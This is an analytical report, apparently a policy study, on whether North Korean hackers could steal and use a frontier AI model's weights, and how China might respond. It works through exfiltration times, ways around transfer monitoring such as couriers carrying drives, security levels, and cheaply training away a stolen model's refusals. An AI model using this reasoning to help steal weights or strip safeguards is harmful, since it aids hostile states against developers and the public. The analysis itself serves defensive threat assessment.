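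An intruder with the same kind of control at an AI company could make the model answer questions, as the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos did. Copying the weights is closer to stealing the keys from the signing service. The intruder has to reach the machines that store the weights, get permission to read them, and transfer a very large file off the company's network before someone cuts the connection.

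The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models. For illustration, a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills one terabyte. The time needed to send it out is

t = 8S / r

where S is the size in bytes, r is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits.

| Outgoing speed the thief can use | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours |
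| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take about as long as the hackers had control of the wallet developers' machines before robbing Binance. At one megabit per second, it would take longer than the time between the September job interview and the theft. A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller but the model slightly worse.

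Anthropic uses the size of its model weights as a defence. In May 2025 it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that stealing them would take long enough for someone to notice. Text answers to customers contain very little data, so a terabyte leaving among them should stand out. Theft is harder to spot in traffic between data centres, because companies have legitimate reasons to move whole models that way.

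South Korean investigators announced in May 2024 that the North Korean group Lazarus had taken 1,014 gigabytes of data from the country's court network between January 2021 and February 2023. They could identify the contents of less than 5 gigabytes, because the records of the rest had disappeared. So the hackers can move a lot of data before anyone stops them. But a court network is easier to break into than a frontier AI company, and if a model took two years to copy, better ones would be free to download before the transfer finished.

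An IT worker would have trouble getting access to the full weights, because few employees need it and a remote contractor who fixes web pages is unlikely to be one of them. The worker could still learn who does have access, as the hackers did from the first computer they infected at Binance. Source code and notes on training methods would probably be easier to steal, since they are much smaller than weights and more employees can open them.

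### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND's report on securing weights sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level (SL) at which a company could probably stop most such attacks.

| Category | Who might carry it out | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
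| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking agencies on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

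The lower levels consist mostly of good, ordinary security. To reach the higher levels, a company has to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can read them, and plan for dishonest employees. At SL5, RAND adds isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

North Korea has more than enough money, people and time for an OC4 operation. The ten-million-dollar budget is less than 0.2% of what the hackers took from Binance, and the country has thousands of trained people. The Binance campaign lasted five months, and because the government shelters its hackers from prosecution, it can let them keep trying for as long as it likes.

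But RAND also credits OC4 attackers with the other resources of a strong state, such as the ability to intercept communications networks, and North Korea has far fewer of these. It would probably have to rely on paid helpers like Chapman for any physical work in the United States. Such helpers may not know who they are working for and would be poorly suited to getting into a data centre. North Korea's usual operations therefore fall near the boundary between OC3 and OC4, though it would be safer to assume OC4 if Kim made stealing a particular model a national priority. A company at SL3 could not count on keeping North Korea out, but one that had actually reached SL4 would have a good chance of doing so.

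Developers' own statements leave a similar gap. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security now met a standard that covers criminal gangs, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that target the company specifically with new techniques or compromised insiders, or sophisticated insiders who act for themselves. TraderTraitor spends months on one company and picks out individual employees, so a similar campaign against Anthropic might well fall outside the standard.

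Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 only for one that could fully automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Against North Korea, the level companies lack is more likely to be SL4. Companies keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them has since come to it.

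### Whether they would want to

Many people who track these groups would consider all this irrelevant, because North Korean hackers want money. Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site, writes that in the worker scheme "the motive isn't technology theft" but wages for the weapons programmes. CrowdStrike agrees that the main motive is financial, and names China as the state most likely to be after AI capabilities. The fake-recruiter fraud made about 350 dollars for each device it infected, and seems to seek many victims rather than valuable ones. TraderTraitor specialises in moving money out of an exchange before anyone can freeze it, and model weights can't be spent like money. Kimsuky does want private AI models, but it can download them for free.

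The usual reply is that North Korean hackers adapt to whatever pays. In 2016 they used the SWIFT payment network to steal 81 million dollars from Bangladesh's central bank. They later turned mostly to cryptocurrency exchanges, which held more money that was easier to move. They have also become better at choosing victims. According to Chainalysis figures that Greig reports, the average loss in a suspected North Korean cryptocurrency hack rose from 50 million dollars in 2021 to 185 million in 2026. In the Drift theft earlier in 2026, which brought in about 290 million dollars, they set up fake companies to win their victims' trust. They could go to the same trouble to steal a model if their government wanted one.

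The sceptics are right about what most of these hackers do today, but their argument from motive does not apply to thefts the state orders for its own use, such as Andariel's. If the state wanted a frontier model, TraderTraitor's methods would probably get its hackers inside the company. It is much less certain that they could then copy the weights unnoticed, since no known North Korean operation has done that against defences built to prevent it.

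## What North Korea could do with stolen weights

If the hackers copied a frontier model's weights, North Korea could run the model for its own hacking and fraud, use it in weapons research, sell or barter it to another state, or threaten the developer with publishing it. Each use requires more than the weights. How much North Korea gains from the theft also depends on what it could already do with a free model.

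### What its hackers already do with AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Genians, which spent months studying logs from servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty there and had at least started using the first two. Ollama had created the key files it makes when first launched, and GPT4All had the kind of database it creates when a user connects a folder of documents. The group also had Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI that could turn stolen recordings into searchable text.

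The operators had also saved Korean-language blog posts and tutorials, including a beginner's guide to machine learning. Genians concluded that the operators were still learning how to build existing models into their attacks.

They also used commercial services. One operator wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. Another request, to search some material for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, ended "Please do not do it haphazardly." The logs do not show whether anyone sent it to an AI service.

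Developers have reported other misuse, such as the scripts and phishing messages that OpenAI described. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that the suspected North Koreans who tampered with victims' coding assistants attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Most of this misuse is routine writing, coding and searching, which a free model does well enough.

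### Running a stolen model

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, with some room left for the text it is working on. The one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model from the transfer-time example has a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, holds

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

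The model just fits on one server, with 128 gigabytes to spare. A second server raises the spare memory to 1,256 gigabytes, enough to serve many users at once.

The leading closed models may be larger than this. Willison (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models. The table assumes that a server costs $500,000, including payments to smugglers, and draws 15 kilowatts, including cooling.

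| Parameters | Fewest servers that can hold the model | Memory left over | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 128 GB | $0.5 million | 15 kW |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2 | 656 GB | $1 million | 30 kW |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 3 | 584 GB | $1.5 million | 45 kW |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 9 | 152 GB | $4.5 million | 135 kW |

Even the largest of these models would cost less than 0.1 per cent of what the hackers took from Binance. North Korea's electricity supply is unreliable, but a diesel generator can produce 135 kilowatts.

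Serving a whole hacking force would take far more chips. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, models attacking a simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. If two servers together process 5,000 tokens a second, an attempt that uses all 100 million takes about five and a half hours. Giving each of a hundred hackers one such attempt a day would take 48 servers, or 384 chips in total. North Korea could easily afford the $24 million cost, but 384 advanced chips are much harder to smuggle than eight.

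UN sanctions have barred the sale of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea since 2017, and the United States separately restricts exports of advanced chips. North Korea could avoid both restrictions by renting servers abroad under a false name. At an assumed four dollars per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost about $560,000 a year. Its hackers already work through foreign infrastructure. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) describes an operator linked to Kimsuky who used Chinese-language tools and Chinese infrastructure, possibly with logistical support from China. But the owner of a rented server can switch it off and may be able to copy its contents.

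The thieves would also need engineers. An open-weight model normally comes with instructions and works with standard software. A stolen one might do neither, so someone would have to work out its design and write the code to run it. The Kimsuky operators who had beginners' tutorials would probably struggle, but they may not be the country's best AI specialists, and a small team would be enough. North Korea is also looking for training abroad. In October 2026, its education chief and Russia's agreed to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

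Chips are therefore the main limit, followed by skilled staff. Neither would likely stop North Korea from running one copy for a small unit. A chip shortage would matter more if the country wanted to serve thousands of hackers or improve the model. Fully retraining a model commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 15 servers. Removing the model's refusals takes much less memory, because engineers can train a small add-on and leave most of the weights unchanged.

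### Why steal a model when others are free?

The most serious objection to worrying about theft is that freely available models have been catching up with the frontier (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). North Korea can already run a free model privately, and it does not need a stolen one to avoid refusals. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but usually complied after a few more attempts.

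That leaves greater capability as the reason to steal weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In May, the research group Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January.

The gap in hacking skills is probably wider. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. Barry reported Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

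A lead of a few months can be converted into the length of task that a model can handle. If L is the lead in months and D is the number of months in which closed models double the length of task they can do, their advantage is

R = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts closed models' lead over open ones at 4.4 months, and says the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When a closed model has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person twelve hours, an open one has the same chance on a task of about seven hours. If hacking followed the same trend, a lead of six and a half months would raise the ratio to about 2.3, and the open model would have an even chance on a task of about five hours.

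Those extra hours could matter in a long break-in, though writing a phishing email doesn't require them. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how either model would do against a bank.

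Free models can already do costly damage for little money. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. That would suit North Korean hackers, who already spend much of their time getting victims to click.

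The Binance and Bybit thefts also suggest that the hackers' main difficulty was reaching the right employees, and a more capable model would help with only part of that. It would help more if it could find unknown flaws in an exchange's systems and let the hackers skip the months of fake job interviews.

The advantage from a stolen model would also be temporary. If open developers keep their present pace, a free model will match a newly released closed one after about three months, or six to seven months in hacking. A slow transfer would use up part of that time. To keep its advantage, North Korea would have to steal repeatedly from companies that would presumably improve their security after the first theft.

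### How unreleased models change the answer

Developers test their strongest models privately before releasing them, and may never release some. A thief who takes one before release gains that extra time as well. If the theft happened four months before release, the thief's lead over free models would be about seven months in general ability and ten or eleven in hacking. Raschka similarly notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

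An unreleased model might also have abilities that defenders have not prepared for. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, but they have withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027.

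The encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found might matter a great deal to cryptocurrency thieves. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that a coin's owner authorised a payment. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the two companies have not said whether the flaws affect that mathematics. If they do, and an attack is practical, a thief could forge payments without tricking anyone. Bitcoin's price would probably collapse once people noticed, so the thief would have to sell quickly.

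Stealing the weights would not automatically give North Korea the attack. Its staff would still have to get the model to find the weakness again, which might take expert guidance and a lot of computing time, although knowing that a weakness exists would help. The researchers' notes would be more useful than the weights for recreating the attack, and much smaller.

Uren's objection is therefore strong for a model the public can already use, since a comparable free one will soon follow. It is much weaker for an unreleased model with a skill no free model has.

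### Weapons research

During a tour of munitions factories in September 2026, Kim Jong Un called for more production and for modernising weapons systems with AI and automation (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). Much of that work needs cameras, sensors and control software, which a chatbot's weights would not supply.

A stolen model would probably add little to the nuclear programme. North Korea already has warheads, which Kim inspected in November (Panda 2026, *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*). To build more, it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, factories and reliable parts. A model could help its engineers write simulation code and search the technical files that Andariel has stolen, but free models can do much of this too.

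Biological weapons are a greater worry, because a small amount of a pathogen can do enormous harm. North Korea would still need laboratories, samples and people who can do the experiments. A government is more likely to have these than a terrorist cell, but it is also more likely to have scientists who already know what an ordinary model could tell them. A stolen model would help most if it could solve research problems that those scientists had been unable to solve.

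### Selling or bartering the model

A buyer would want proof that the weights were genuine. North Korea could run the model on a server it controlled and let the buyer compare the model's answers with those from the developer's public service. If the model were unreleased, the buyer could not make that comparison and would need its own tests.

The price of a stolen model would fall quickly. Buyers could resell their copies, and North Korea could secretly sell to several of them. A buyer who expects a similar free model in three months has little reason to pay much for a stolen copy of a released model.

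North Korea may not want cash, having just taken billions from Binance. It has more trouble getting goods that sanctions keep out, such as chips. It could ease its chip shortage by offering another government a copy of the weights in return for time on that government's servers.

Russia would be an obvious trading partner, given its growing ties with Pyongyang. A country with its own AI companies could get more out of the weights than North Korea, by studying the model's design or using the model's answers to train another one. Bartering the weights could therefore benefit North Korea more than keeping them, provided it found a trading partner before other models caught up.

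### Extorting the developer

The hackers could send the developer a piece of the weights as proof and threaten to publish the rest. North Koreans have tried similar extortion on a smaller scale, as when an IT worker extorted an employer and published its source code.

The developer would have little reason to pay, because the hackers could keep a copy and come back with a new demand. American sanctions also forbid companies to pay the North Korean government. The threat would also matter less as free models catch up with the stolen one.

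Extorting the company would reveal a theft it might not have noticed, and give Washington a reason to ask Beijing for help while the hackers were still using the model. Publishing the weights would give every rival the same model. A government that valued its copy would probably keep the theft secret. Extortion makes more sense for a few IT workers who had stolen a model they could not run.

### What would alarm Beijing

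China has so far shown little concern about North Koreans having ordinary AI tools. In October 2026, SHARE Technology, a company in Hunan that makes AI videos and agents, hosted a North Korean film delegation. *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents* (Hou, 2026) quotes a press release saying the visitors expressed a "clear intention to cooperate". A film delegation is different from a hacking unit, but the company evidently wasn't embarrassed by the visit.

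Chinese companies also publish some of the best models that North Korea can download. Beijing has let them do so even though anyone, including Kimsuky, can run these models without supervision. It would be odd for Chinese officials to treat the theft of a released American model as an emergency when they expect a Chinese company to publish something similar within months. They might worry more about hacking skills, where Chinese models are further behind, but even there the lag is only six or seven months.

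Most of the likely uses would not frighten China's leaders. North Korea already robs foreign exchanges and obtains remote jobs, and the model would help it do more of both. China would not welcome help for the nuclear programme, but it has lived with North Korean warheads for years. Extortion would mainly hurt an American company. A barter deal with Russia might annoy Beijing by increasing Moscow's influence over Kim, but that would give Beijing a reason to compete with Russia rather than cooperate with Washington.

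Chinese banks and power grids would be in greater danger if North Korea stole an unreleased model that could break their cryptography or find flaws faster than engineers could fix them. Even if Kim never meant to use it against China, an attack on another country could spread to China, or someone could steal the model from North Korea. A serious biological weapons project would be similarly alarming because an outbreak could cross the border.

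Selling the weights to terrorists or criminals would worry China too, because the buyers would not depend on China for trade or protection as Kim does. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would make it available to all such groups at once. The shared-threat argument is most convincing in these cases, but they are less likely than another round of cryptocurrency theft.

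## North Korean operators on Chinese soil and the internet links through China and Russia

If a theft did frighten Beijing, Chinese officials could go after the North Koreans who work in China, or they could cut one of the two cables that connect North Korea to the internet. Cutting the cable would take only one order to a state-owned telecoms company, but it would do little to stop hackers who live abroad, and Russia could keep North Korea online.

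### From the Chilbosan Hotel to a factory dormitory

Stories about North Korean hackers in Shenyang go back more than twenty years. SoraNews24 (2014) traces one to a 2009 report by Steve Sin, a US Army major and senior analyst in South Korea. Sin wrote that members of a hacking unit called Unit 121 worked from the Chilbosan, a luxury hotel in the city. He cited a defector who had said in 2004 that hacking teams worked there, so the two accounts may not be independent. According to ChinaFile, another defector, Kim Heung-Kwang, described a secret network of hackers in Shenyang, where the North Korean government also ran a restaurant and other businesses.

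These early accounts are of little use for estimating the number of hackers. SoraNews24 reports both an estimate of 17,000 hackers in the unit and a defector's count of ten teams of fewer than five members, or at most 40 people.

The Chilbosan reportedly closed in 2017 or 2018 because of UN measures and foreign pressure, so China can close a well-known building when it has to. But the American think tank CNAS (2021) thought the hotel was probably one of many such outposts, and hackers can work from an ordinary flat with little more than laptops and an internet connection.

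The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports more recent signs of hacking from China. The security firm Trellix linked Kimsuky to a spying campaign against at least 19 embassies and foreign ministries. The hackers kept Chinese working hours and stopped for Chinese national holidays, but worked through Korean ones. Trellix suggested that they were in China or used Chinese contractors. The holidays are better evidence than the hours, because Chinese and Korean time differ by only one hour.

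The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has published the most detailed account of the IT workers. Its October 2025 report gives these estimates for early 2025.

| Location of IT workers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Russia | 150 | 300 |
| Laos | 20 | 40 |
| Guinea | 5 | 10 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5 | 15 |
| Tanzania | Not given | Under 10 |
| Nigeria | Not given | Under 10 |
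| Cambodia | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inside North Korea | 450 | 1,200 |

China hosts about four in five of the workers outside North Korea. Older estimates of the number abroad were much higher, with UN experts putting it at between 3,000 and 10,000 in 2023. The monitoring team calls its own figures conservative, so some of the drop may come from stricter counting.

The table does not count hackers specifically. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) warns against treating IT workers and state hackers as the same people. The state's hacking units are good at hiding stolen money, but in one case the IT workers seemed less skilled at that than at writing blockchain programs. The two groups sometimes cooperate, but outsiders don't know whether they do it routinely. Police who raided an IT team in Shenyang might find the thieves, someone who knew them, or only programmers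 building websites.

The monitoring team's case studies include Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company, which has 15 people in Fengcheng, near the border city of Dandong. They share a dormitory at a Chinese-owned clothing factory, and their director has ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. They build gambling websites for about $5,000 each, plus a monthly maintenance fee, and have sold personal data taken from clients' databases.

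Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation, which belongs to North Korea's atomic energy ministry, has teams in Shenyang and Dandong. In Dalian, an animation studio called Shepherd Boy had contact with known North Korean hackers and used many of the same helpers as they did. One helper was a Chinese citizen whose identity North Koreans used, with permission, to open accounts. Another company, Ryugyong, has operated in China since at least 2012. Its staff held diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone parts in China or ship them through the country.

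### What local police could do

Checking visas and address registrations is the simplest place to start. Chinese law requires foreigners to register their address with the police, normally within 24 hours of arriving. Officers in Fengcheng could ask the factory owner for the registrations of everyone in the dormitory. Anyone who had not registered would be breaking the law, and anyone registered as a garment worker would have trouble explaining why they were working as a programmer.

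Police could also check for expired papers. The monitoring team lists a passport that expired in September 2022 for Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean bank official in Shenyang. Yu was still doing business there in early 2025, perhaps on a newer passport.

Front companies are another weak point. Recorded Future (2025) found a network of them across China, each with a website largely copied from a real firm's. An inspector who visited the registered address could soon tell whether the company did the work it advertised. The authorities could then cancel a fake company's licence and freeze its bank account, though its managers could register another under a new name.

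Landlords may be the easiest people to pressure. A factory owner who houses North Korean programmers has a business to lose and can't move it to North Korea. Beijing could also punish a Chinese citizen for breaking housing or labour rules without accusing North Korea of anything. That would damage relations with Kim less than arresting his agents, and it might persuade other landlords to ask their tenants more questions.

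None of these steps would recover a stolen model unless police also seized the computers. If an inspector visited a week before the raid, the operators would have time to copy the weights and wipe the disks. So police would have to search the rooms without warning, which would require a reliable address and an order from someone senior enough to risk a quarrel with North Korea.

The operators' rooms would be difficult to find without a tip. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean labourers of all kinds work in China. If MSMT's earlier count of IT workers still holds, they make up between 1 and 8 per cent of that total. The search may also be getting harder. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea’s overseas workers fund the regime* reports that some companies now spread labourers in smaller groups across dozens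 of sites, including clothing and seafood factories around Dandong.

### Does Beijing know?

Beijing certainly knows that large numbers of North Koreans work in China. Between 2023 and 2025 it sent home 10,000 to 20,000 of them, according to the MSMT labour report, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The CECC, a US congressional commission on China, also reports that after the border reopened in August 2023, the authorities sent some North Koreans back while accepting new workers for seafood plants. Chinese brokers have advertised North Koreans by age and skill on WeChat, a messaging service that the government monitors closely. A trade this large and open probably could not continue if the central government wanted to end it.

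In 2024 one of the governments behind the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also told China about four groups of IT workers, including Mangyongdae and the Dalian studio, so Chinese officials can no longer plausibly claim ignorance of them. According to the team, China did not indicate that it had done anything in response. It may have acted without saying so, since IT workers were among the North Koreans it sent home that year in groups of up to a few hundred.

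There is also evidence that North Korean managers hide IT workers from the Chinese authorities. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes a company that sought residency permits from China's foreign ministry by presenting IT workers as employees of a trading firm. Other companies tried to bring them in as garment labourers. Such disguises would be unnecessary if Beijing welcomed IT workers as openly as it does seafood packers. The workers also deceive Chinese employers. In late 2023, Mangyongdae staff used false identities to get work with a regional hospital network in China, putting patients' data at risk.

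Local corruption could explain why some teams survive for years. A factory owner earns rent, a city gets cheap labour, and a police officer may take money to skip an inspection. But bribery of officials is a guess, because the Chinese partners in the monitoring team's case studies are mostly business owners and people who lent their identities. Neglect is also possible, especially before 2024, because a programmer who cheats an American company causes no trouble for the police in Dandong.

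Events in 2025 suggest that China can tighten control when it wants to. Chinese police reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker on suspicion of stealing Chinese military secrets, in March according to one of the monitoring team's reports and April according to the other. The team also found that the authorities were watching IT workers more closely, and that by July new ones were having trouble entering the country. Ordinary labourers kept arriving over the same period, so Chinese officials could apparently tell the two groups apart.

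The most likely explanation is that Beijing permits North Korean labour as a matter of policy and pays little attention to what the IT workers do until they harm China. Deception and local neglect help the workers stay, but neither explains why the companies named in 2024 were still a problem a year later. The known crackdown followed the suspected theft of China's own secrets, and Chinese police might not respond the same way to the theft of an American model.

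A crackdown would also move many workers without stopping their work. Greig reports that when IT workers had trouble entering China, one North Korean company leased a building where they could use Chinese internet service in Sinuiju, across the river from Dandong, China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says workers inside North Korea may earn about as much as those abroad, although their connections are less reliable and they depend more on foreign helpers.

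Workers have also moved between host countries. One team left Laos and began working in Vladivostok, in Russia's far east, in late 2023. The monitoring team thought Russia might receive between 350 and 1,800 IT workers in 2025. The higher figure exceeds its estimate for all the North Korean IT workers in China, so Russia might have room for most of the people China expelled.

### A country with one internet provider

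Most North Koreans have no access to the global internet. Universities, government departments, large companies, the military's hacking units and foreigners with smartphones have access, all through one provider, Star JV. CircleID (2017) quotes Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring firm Dyn, who counted only four routes to the country. A route is a public notice that tells other networks where to send traffic for a block of addresses.

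China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese company, has connected Star JV to the rest of the world since 2010. For about a year from 2012, North Korea also had a satellite link through the operator Intelsat. Otherwise it relied on the Chinese connection alone until 1 October 2017, when a route through Russia's TransTeleCom appeared. 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) explains that TransTeleCom is a subsidiary of the Russian railway operator and lays its fibre-optic cable beside the tracks. The line into North Korea presumably uses the railway bridge over the Tumen River, the only crossing between the two countries.

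The Russian link may have doubled North Korea's bandwidth, according to the security firm FireEye (Alpeyev, 2017, *North Korea Gets Second Route to Internet Via Russia Link*). It was small by most countries' standards. The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) counted 256 North Korean addresses reachable through the link. Madory and Martyn Williams, the specialist who wrote about the link for 38 North, speculated that Pyongyang had become wary of depending on China. Security experts quoted in *North Korea gets second web connection via Russian firm* (2017) worried that the link would undermine American efforts to isolate the country.

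Chinese and Russian companies have since worked to improve the service. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team names China Unicom, TransTeleCom and Cenbong, a Hong Kong internet provider. It notes that a 2016 UN resolution requires countries to suspend technical cooperation with North Korean state bodies, with limited exemptions. Neither Beijing nor Moscow seems to be preparing to use the cables as a threat.

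### What past outages showed

When its only internet link ran through China, North Korea was easy to knock offline. North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* calls that link a single point of failure for the whole country. In December 2014, days after the United States blamed it for the Sony Pictures hack, North Korea lost its connection for more than nine hours. Many people suspected an American attack, but the US government never confirmed one. The hacking collective Anonymous claimed responsibility for most of the other attacks on the link.

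The Washington Post reported that in 2017 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, used a flood of traffic to attack the computers and internet connection of hackers from North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The operation was due to end on 30 September, and North Korea's internet link through Russia came online the next day. The timing suggests that the link was a response to the attack, but it may be a coincidence. TransTeleCom told 38 North that its connection with North Korea rested on a 2009 agreement, and companies rarely arrange a cross-border link in a few days.

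The Russian cable gave North Korea a spare connection, but it could not protect servers and routers inside the country from being overloaded. In January 2022 an attack of this kind repeatedly took down North Korean websites. An American hacker later said he had done it alone, in revenge for a North Korean attempt to hack him.

These outages caused little visible trouble for North Korea's hackers. The 2014 failure did not stop them from robbing Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Two months after the 2022 outages, they stole more than 600 million dollars from Axie Infinity, an online game whose players trade in cryptocurrency. But the interruptions lasted hours or days, so they are weak evidence of what a cut-off of several months would do.

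### Would cutting the cable stop a stolen model?

If the thieves had the one-terabyte model from the earlier example on a computer in Shenyang, sending it to Pyongyang would take 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second or 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Outsiders don't know how much of North Korea's bandwidth a hacking unit could use, but even at the slower speed, Beijing would have less than a day to learn of the theft, believe the American account and order China Unicom to cut the link.

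If China cut its link six hours into the slower transfer, 270 gigabytes would already have arrived. That part would be of little use without the rest, so the cut would help if North Korea had no other connection. But the thieves could send the remaining 730 gigabytes through Russia in about 16 hours at the same speed. China would only delay them briefly unless Russia cut its cable too. Russia would face the same problem if it acted alone.

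The thieves could also avoid the cables. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and people and goods cross the border at Dandong regularly. If a courier takes a day to carry the drive from Shenyang to Pyongyang, the equivalent speed is

r = 8S / t = 8 × 10¹² bits / 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 megabits per second

A courier carrying a model on a drive would be almost as fast as the slower internet transfer, and could carry ten models on ten drives in the same time. Customs officers would have to find the small drives in the courier's luggage, which is harder than monitoring a cable but does not require Russia's help.

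The model might never need to enter North Korea. Operators in Shenyang could run it on a rented server in another country and use it through an ordinary Chinese internet connection. Cutting North Korea's cable would mainly disrupt their reports home. Their superiors in Pyongyang could still use the model over the Russian link, however slow it was, because their questions and its answers would be short pieces of text.

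Beijing might find it more useful to monitor the cable than to cut it. A terabyte sent to a country with so few users should stand out even if the thieves encrypted it, because encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size. China Unicom could trace the sender and pass an address to the police. Careful hackers would expect this and send the data by courier, but not all are careful. The monitoring team linked devices used by one of the bureau's units to just nine consecutive internet addresses.

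Cutting the cable would also be hard to hide. Madory and Williams spotted the Russian route the day it appeared, and analysts would notice the loss of the Chinese one just as quickly. The cut would disrupt ministries and universities that had nothing to do with the theft, and Kim would probably see it as a hostile act. He would also have a reason to rely more on TransTeleCom, so China would lose some of the influence it was trying to use. In the earlier comparison, T would be high and H, the harm prevented, would be low.

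China's power over people and premises therefore matters more than its control of the cable. Chinese police can seize the disks and detain the operators for questioning, and Russia can't undo that. But police would have to act before someone copies the weights elsewhere, which could take a few hours. China had received the information on the four IT teams at least nine months before the monitoring team published its report in October 2025, and had still not indicated any action by then.

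## Dandong Hongxiang and China's selective enforcement

China has moved much faster than it did with the four IT teams. In 2016 the authorities froze a businesswoman's stake in Dandong Hongxiang, her trading company in Dandong, within about a month of a visit from American prosecutors. This is the best-documented case of Beijing acting against a North Korean network at Washington's request. It is also an example of selective enforcement, or acting against some violators and leaving others alone according to political need.

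### How the company moved dollars for a sanctioned bank

Ma Xiaohong began trading with North Korea in 1996, at age 24, by buying its scrap metal. According to Myers (2018), a New York Times reporter who investigated her case, officials in Dandong named her one of the city's ten outstanding women, and she became a delegate to the provincial legislature in 2013.

Her company said in a presentation that it had handled more than a fifth of all trade between China and North Korea in 2010. Journalists often repeat the figure, but it looks doubtful. According to customs records, the company did about $532 million of trade with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015, or roughly $112 million a year. North Korea's total foreign trade in 2014 was $7.6 billion, so the company's share was about 1.5 per cent. Ma owned other businesses, which may explain part of the gap.

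American prosecutors cared most about the company's work for a North Korean bank, Korea Kwangson. In August 2009 the US Treasury cut Kwangson off from the American financial system for serving two companies tied to North Korea's arms trade. This was a serious problem for the bank's customers because many foreign sellers want dollars, and dollar transfers between foreign companies generally pass through a bank in the United States.

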